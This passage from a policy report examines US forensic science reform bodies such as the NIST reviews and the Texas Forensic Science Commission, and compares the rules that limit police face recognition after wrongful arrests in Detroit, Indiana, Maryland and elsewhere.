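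The second kind of work is the foundation review, which examines the research on a method, such as the 2023 review of bite-mark comparison. The Commission had asked for something similar, and Congress began paying for the reviews in 2018. The review of DNA mixtures appeared in December 2024, more than three years after its draft. In between, the reviewers considered almost 450 pages of public comments and added newer studies, according to NIST (2024).

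These reviews are the closest U.S. equivalent to the agency that Congress never created, but they are slow. Reviewers presented their work on firearms at a meeting in 2022, but the draft had still not been released in late November 2026, according to NIST's *Firearm Examination* page. Judges are already arguing about firearms evidence. They can also ignore a finished review, and the law does not require prosecutors to wait for one.

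NIST has meanwhile cut some of the research that could replace examiners' visual judgment. In May 2024 it stopped funding CSAFE, a university center for forensic statistics, a year before the contract ended and after its own budget had fallen by 8 percent. The center had 28 projects under way and helped train public defenders in basic science. Ommen and colleagues say its software for comparing bullets had very low error rates and was ready for laboratories to use. In the International Association for Identification's *NIST Forensic Programs Terminated* (2025), a group of forensic science organizations said that NIST had also terminated its firearms and toolmarks laboratory, which was building reference databases for the same purpose. Both accounts come from people who wanted the money restored, but they agree on what would be lost. Courts may exclude visual comparison before its replacement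 is finished.

### Texas

Texas gave a state commission legal power over crime laboratories, which federal law had done only for DNA. The legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005. Its nine members are seven people from science and medicine, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The commission accredits crime laboratories, licenses their analysts and investigates negligence and misconduct.

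Laboratories in Texas must also report their own serious failures. The Texas Forensic Science Commission had received 416 of these reports by November 2025, along with 409 complaints from outsiders, according to its *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2025). In one report, a state laboratory in Weslaco said that a drug analyst had deliberately altered a form in a case file. In another, which the commission considered in April 2026, a laboratory in Austin admitted fitting an instrument with a different part from the one used when it validated the method. People outside the laboratories probably would not have noticed either problem. The reports reveal errors that used to surface only by accident, but they do not show that Texas laboratories make fewer mistakes than others, because no other state has comparable figures.

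The commission has less power over judges. In 2015 the Innocence Project complained about the bite-mark evidence that had helped convict Steven Chaney of murder. The commission investigated, although bite-mark comparison was not one of its accredited disciplines. In 2016 it recommended that courts stop admitting such evidence until research showed it to be reliable, but it could not order them to. It was still dealing with old cases in April 2026, when it postponed a decision on another Innocence Project complaint about a conviction involving bite marks until it had read the trial transcript, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2026).

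The commission's work on firearms may do more good. After investigating the case of a prisoner named Nanon Williams, it set up a working group of examiners, lawyers and statisticians. By March 2026 the group had approved blind verification policies for every laboratory that does firearms comparisons. Under blind verification, a second examiner checks a comparison without knowing the first one's answer. The group is also preparing tables that will show how reliable examiners are on evidence of different quality. Courts have mostly lacked this information, and detectives who use facial recognition on blurry images need the same kind of table.

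The commission would probably have little authority over such a detective today. Its mandatory rules cover accredited laboratories and disciplines. It also licenses people who analyze digital and multimedia evidence, but that license is voluntary.

### Reopening old cases

Better laboratories don't help people already convicted. Since 2013, Texas has let prisoners challenge a conviction when new scientific evidence contradicts the evidence at trial. The prisoner must show that the jury probably would not have convicted had it seen the new evidence. Chaney won under this law in 2018, when the state's highest criminal court also declared him innocent.

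Oregon's newer law names discredited methods, so prisoners don't have to prove again that a method is bad. That appears to have helped Robert Lyons, the first person to benefit, but it is too early to say how many others will benefit. Such a list helps only people convicted with a method that legislators thought to include.

Neither kind of law requires anyone to look for the prisoners. Someone has to know that the science has changed and then find a lawyer, and many of the defendants in the FBI hair review don't seem to have got that far. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed no money for the federal grant program that pays for wrongful conviction reviews. Congress gave the program $11.5 million, slightly less than before, according to the Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations' *Budget Brief* (2026).

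These laws allow convictions to be reopened, so they would also do little for most people harmed by face searches. Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon, for example, were never convicted.

### Power and money

| Reform | What it could do | Who could end it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Forensic Science | Would have been an independent federal agency | – | Congress never created it |
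| National Commission on Forensic Science | Advise the attorney general | The Justice Department | Ended in April 2017 |
| PCAST's 2016 report | Persuade judges and lawyers | – | Justice Department rejected it; some courts have used it |
| OSAC standards | Guide laboratories that choose to follow them | NIST or Congress | Running, with fewer subcommittees |
| NIST foundation reviews | Publish findings on whether methods work | NIST or Congress | Running slowly; firearms draft unreleased |
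| CSAFE research center | Develop and test new methods | NIST | Federal funding ended in May 2024 |
| Texas Forensic Science Commission | License, accredit and investigate | The Texas legislature | Running, with a larger budget |

Independence affects what a body is willing to find, but it was not enough to protect these bodies. CSAFE, a university center that worked with police laboratories but did not belong to them, lost its funding. The Texas commission, which includes a prosecutor and works closely with police laboratories, has lasted more than 20 years because state law requires it to exist. Its state budget rose from about $554,000 in 2025 to just over $1 million in 2026.

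OSAC could easily have ended, as the Commission did. The Justice Department was paying for it in 2017, and a NIST official told the Commission's members that his agency could not sustain OSAC alone. OSAC survived, and in 2026 Congress gave it $3.5 million through NIST's own budget.

The same budget gave NIST $1.5 million to evaluate whether forensic methods work, and gave the Justice Department $115 million, about 77 times as much, for a program that expands DNA testing. Clearing a backlog of DNA samples is a good use of money because testing them can help catch rapists and free innocent people, but DNA testing is the forensic method that least needs evaluating.

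Federal money has produced lasting reform when it came with a condition. In 2005 Texas was about to lose a $448,887 federal grant for its crime laboratories because the federal government had begun requiring states to have a government body that could investigate such laboratories. The legislature created its commission that year, and a legislative analysis of the bill listed the grant as a reason.

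## What rules now limit police face recognition, and do they address the causes?

Most rules on police face recognition limit what officers may do with a match, and few require anyone to measure how often matches are wrong. Limits on use can still prevent wrongful arrests, because most known cases depended on what officers did after the search. But the most common limit has worked badly.

### Calling a match a lead

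Many departments tell officers that a search result is only an investigative lead. Orlando's police had such a policy when they sought the arrest of Beau Burgess, one of the 15 people on the ACLU's list. According to Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice, officers suspected Burgess of fraud and theft at a hotel after a search returned a decades-old mugshot of him. They put him in a photo lineup, and a hotel employee picked him. His timecard showed he had been at work 70 miles away. The department at first denied using face recognition, but an internal investigation later found that it had.

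The officers may not have broken their policy, which told them not to act "solely" on a search result, because they also had a witness. The ACLU of Maryland wrote to the state's police that officers in most of the known wrongful arrests had received such warnings and made the arrests anyway.

In 2024 California lawmakers considered a bill to stop police from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest, search or warrant. Critics, including several men whom police had wrongly arrested after face searches, thought the bill left police too much leeway, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*.

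### What Detroit agreed to

Robert Williams's lawsuit produced much stricter rules. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new police directives, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce the agreement until June 28, 2028, and until then the department may not try to weaken the new protections.

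Officers may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, based only on a face recognition lead and a lineup. They need "additional independent reliable evidence." Before a lineup, a supervisor must also confirm that reliable evidence apart from the search suggests that the suspect committed the crime. A witness who picks a lookalike can therefore no longer be the only support for the software's match.

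Only a person who saw the suspect in person counts as a witness, which excludes anyone who, like the person who picked Williams, saw the thief only on video. Whoever runs the lineup must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. These rules would have made it much harder for the detective near St. Louis to steer a guard toward Christopher Gatlin.

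The directive is less convincing when it tells officers to avoid fillers who look so much like the suspect that someone who knows him might confuse them, such as people in pictures found through face recognition. If software found the suspect, fillers who look equally like the culprit would be the obvious way to protect an innocent lookalike. Detroit instead requires other evidence before a lineup. That is probably safer, since a lineup of near-doubles would also confuse witnesses who remember the real culprit.

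Detroit also tries to deal with poor images. An examiner must reject an unsuitable probe image, and a second examiner and a supervisor must agree on any lead. Their report must show the original image beside any edited version and list anything that makes the result less reliable. The report includes a warning that a result "will always be false" if the culprit is not in the database.

The report must also give the number and dates of the person's other photographs in the database. If the police hold five pictures of a man and the software picked out only the oldest, the detective has reason to doubt the match. The detective must attach the report to any warrant request, so nobody in Detroit can present the software as "a credible source," as a Louisiana detective did. Two commanding officers must approve the request in writing.

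Police may use face recognition to search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and first-degree home invasions. Under that rule, a police face recognition search would not have made suspects of Angela Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Randal Quran Reid, who were all accused of fraud or theft.

The rules do not define how strong the additional evidence must be. Suppose a match from a poor picture has a 23 percent chance of being right, as in the earlier illustration of a search without a threshold. Detectives then learn that the man owns a gray jacket like the culprit's, as do half the innocent men they might have checked. The chance that he is the culprit rises only to about 37 percent. If phone records instead place him near the scene, and only one innocent man in 100 would have been there, it rises to about 97 percent. Both figures assume that the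 real culprit would always fit the evidence. Detroit's form for recording the additional evidence has boxes for DNA hits, fingerprint hits and phone records, but also one for "witness statements."

### What the states require

Indiana's law, which took effect on July 1, 2025 (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Eyewitness identification procedures*, 2025), resembles the Detroit agreement but is weaker. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have identified a suspect through face recognition may not hold a lineup without "other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The evidence does not have to be reliable, and a detective could argue that his own comparison of two photographs is enough. The clause also covers only lineups, so it would not have applied in Kimberlee Williams's case, where detectives compared the pictures themselves and went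 straight to a judge.

Florida police sought at least three of the 15 known arrests. Two matching bills there in 2026 would have required a reason for the lineup that was independent of the software, but Right on Crime reports that neither received a hearing.

A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Another bill, introduced in January, would only require the attorney general to report on how accurate the available software is and how police use it, then recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

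Maryland's law, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), is far more detailed. Since October 2024, it has barred prosecutors from using a face match as evidence at trial. Police can use one to support a warrant, but only with "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification." Read literally, this requires the other evidence to justify the arrest by itself, which would be stricter than Detroit's rule. But the law does not settle whether a witness who picks the software's suspect from a lineup has supplied such evidence, and many detectives would think so. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) does not resolve this, telling officers only that results are leads that need "further investigation."

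Maryland also limits searches to listed crimes, such as violent offenses, stalking and human trafficking, but the list includes any crime that presents "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety," which police could interpret broadly. Officers may not search with sketches or identify people in live video, and a trained person must check each result. Judges must generally exclude evidence that comes from a forbidden search. Each agency must audit itself every year, and anyone can sue to make an agency comply.

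Even this law might not have protected Kimberlee Williams. It covers software used "by or at the direction of a law enforcement agency," but in her case someone on an email list ran the search for a bank investigator. Unless that person worked for the police, officers could argue that the law did not apply.

| Cause of wrongful arrests | Detroit | Indiana | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a lookalike | Police need reliable, independent evidence before a lineup | Police need "other evidence" before a lineup | No rule on when police may hold a lineup |
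| Officer trusts his own comparison | Arrest needs other reliable evidence | Not covered | Warrant needs independently obtained evidence |
| Poor or edited picture | Examiner must reject unsuitable pictures and disclose edits | Not covered | Sketches banned, but no standard for photographs |
| Judge does not know about the search | Report goes with the warrant request | Not covered | Prosecutors must tell the defense |
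| Nobody has tested the system on real cases | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mistakes in old cases | Audit of 2017–2023 | Not covered | Not covered |

### Have police followed the rules?

Detroit police have responded mostly by running far fewer face recognition searches. They ran 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, which calls the 2025 figure a 91 percent drop from 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the policy changes it made in August 2024. But its chief had announced tighter rules a year earlier, after Porcha Woodruff's case became public, so bad publicity may have begun to reduce searches before the court order did.

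The searches also produce fewer leads. In 2020, 60 percent of 115 requests produced a possible match, while in 2025 only one of nine searches produced a lead. If the old rate still held, nine searches would produce one lead or none only about 0.4 percent of the time. Examiners have probably become stricter, though the pictures may also have been worse. Seven of the nine pictures came from security cameras, and all nine showed Black males, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

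The same report counts no searches that violated policy during 2025, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts none through February 15. These counts are the department's assessment of its own compliance, and they cover only searches. Most of the known mistakes happened later, in lineups and warrant requests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, although its own directive requires an annual evaluation that includes the number of cases in which the technology helped.

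The settlement also gave Detroit's police department 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 10, 2023, in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead. If a case rested on the lead alone, or on a lead and a lineup, the department must tell the prosecutor.

The Detroit police audit is the closest equivalent in face recognition to the FBI's hair review. Some of the people in those cases may have been convicted. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, says that a search and a lineup result often put defendants under heavy pressure to plead guilty. A police spokesperson confirmed in 2026 that the audit was finished but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. As with the hair review, outsiders don't know which cases it covered. The settlement requires police to notify prosecutors but not the people they arrested.

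Maryland's figures are less informative. Six agencies reported 86 searches and 49 possible matches for 2024, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026). The match rate, 57 percent, is close to Detroit's in 2020. The law requires agencies to count the possible matches that led to further investigation, but not arrests or matches that turned out to be wrong, so the state cannot calculate its error rate from these reports. But the courts have enforced at least part of the state's rules. Berman describes an appeals decision that excluded face recognition evidence because prosecutors had disclosed it late and had not laid an adequate foundation for it.

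Lawmakers may also loosen existing rules. A Maryland General Assembly bill, *Law Enforcement*, would let police use face recognition to investigate certain crimes when the picture came from a camera on the outside of a home.

### Who has to test anything?

Colorado and Washington set requirements for government users of face recognition, including an accountability report, training and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. How much the testing protects people depends on the pictures used. A test on passport photographs would satisfy a loosely written requirement, but police would learn little from it about how well the system works in their own searches.

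A federal bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, would require law enforcement agencies that use the technology to undergo yearly NIST tests for accuracy and bias. The US Commission on Civil Rights went further in 2024, recommending regular testing of systems already in use to confirm that their error rates are low in the real world. The National Academies wanted NIST to set enforceable standards, including a minimum picture quality and a maximum error rate, with stricter limits for riskier uses. The Congressional Research Service presents all of these as options Congress may consider. White House guidance from April 2025 on how agencies use and buy AI applies to the federal government, not to the city and county police who sought most of the known arrests.

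The drugstore chain Rite Aid has faced tougher action over face recognition than any police department. It used the technology to spot supposed shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission cited inadequate safeguards before Rite Aid deployed the system and more false positives in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. The commission regulates businesses and has no such power over police forces.

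The European Union's AI Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, and it requires agencies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, be open about them and keep humans in charge, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). Critics say the exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what the Act seems to restrict. Human oversight may also achieve less than legislators hope, because people miss many of the software's mistakes.

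British rules are mostly voluntary. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to, and only two had published any by 2025. Under national guidance, forces should check whether a tool affects racial groups differently, but Jorgensen and colleagues found little advice in it on how to do this. They also say that forces rarely do or publish such evaluations. The Home Office has announced plans for stronger laws on police face recognition. A law could matter a great deal because police chiefs have changed the match threshold without telling the public.

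### Bans

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition at all, according to Yu and Wessler. In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Under the bill, agencies could use it again only if Congress explicitly authorized them to (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

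The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the city's policies the best in the nation but also calls any police use of face recognition "deeply problematic." Ramis Wadood, one of the ACLU's lawyers, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches "should be zero." His reasons are that the software is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin, and that police in other towns keep making the same mistakes.

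Advocates of bans also worry about surveillance, and better software strengthens that argument. US immigration officers reportedly use a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for a match, and their agency keeps each photograph for 15 years. A perfectly accurate app would make it easier for officers to identify anyone they photograph.

Police and vendors argue that rules can remove the danger of face recognition and keep the benefit. The Michigan State Police say a ban would force examiners to compare pictures by hand, making investigations slow and costly and putting the public at more risk. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, supported Maryland's law, and its lobbyist Jake Parker praised the law for not "placing undue limits" on tools that police use every day (*Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use*, 2024). Right on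 Crime also prefers rules, and wants legislatures to require accurate reporting, audits and an inventory of the technology police use.

The middle position has some support among people with reason to be wary. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain, most of them recruited for their work on racial bias. Participants rejected only three of 13 police uses of AI outright. All three groups that rated live face recognition thought it acceptable in specific settings with rigorous checks. The participants were not a sample of the public, and the researchers did not ask about searches of recorded pictures.

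Detroit's experience offers some support for both strict rules and a complete ban. Nobody is known to have been wrongly arrested there after a face search since Woodruff in February 2023, which suggests that strict rules can work, although such cases often take months to surface. But under those rules, face searches gave detectives only one lead in 2025, so a ban would have deprived detectives of only that lead. Under the looser rules of 2020, they would have lost about 69 possible matches, though we don't know how many of those were right.

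A ban's effect also depends on its wording. Detroit has not paid a face recognition vendor since 2022 because the state police run searches for it, as they do for other Michigan departments. A ban that covers only the software a city owns would still let its detectives ask a neighboring department to identify someone, as Fargo's detectives did. Bans can also expire, as California's ban on live face recognition with police body cameras did at the start of 2023.

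### What the rules leave out

The biggest gap is the lack of testing on pictures from real crimes. Detroit's examiners must reject unsuitable images, but nobody has shown them when a picture is too poor to trust, so they rely on their own judgment. Hair examiners decided whether a hair was good enough to compare in the same way. The laws in Colorado and Washington may help if officials interpret "testing" to include surveillance stills.

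Most of the people who choose from the candidate list are also untested. Maryland requires them to train every year, and the department that designs the course had to consider whether any proficiency tests were available and relevant, but it did not have to use one. A reviewer who wrongly picks someone from a third of the lists that don't include the culprit could complete the training every year and never learn of these mistakes.

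Outside Detroit, these rules also do nothing for people arrested before the rules took effect. Maryland's disclosure requirement helps defendants now facing charges, but it does not require anyone to tell a prisoner who pleaded guilty in 2019 that his case began with a face search.

The rules also do not require detectives to check whether the suspect could have been at the crime scene. Detroit lists a timeline as one kind of evidence officers might gather, but they can choose another. Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes, and a few phone calls or bank records would have raised serious doubts about each arrest. The rules mostly do not cover what happens after an arrest. Those in Detroit, Indiana and Maryland would not have required anyone to tell Fargo's police sooner that Lipps was in custody.
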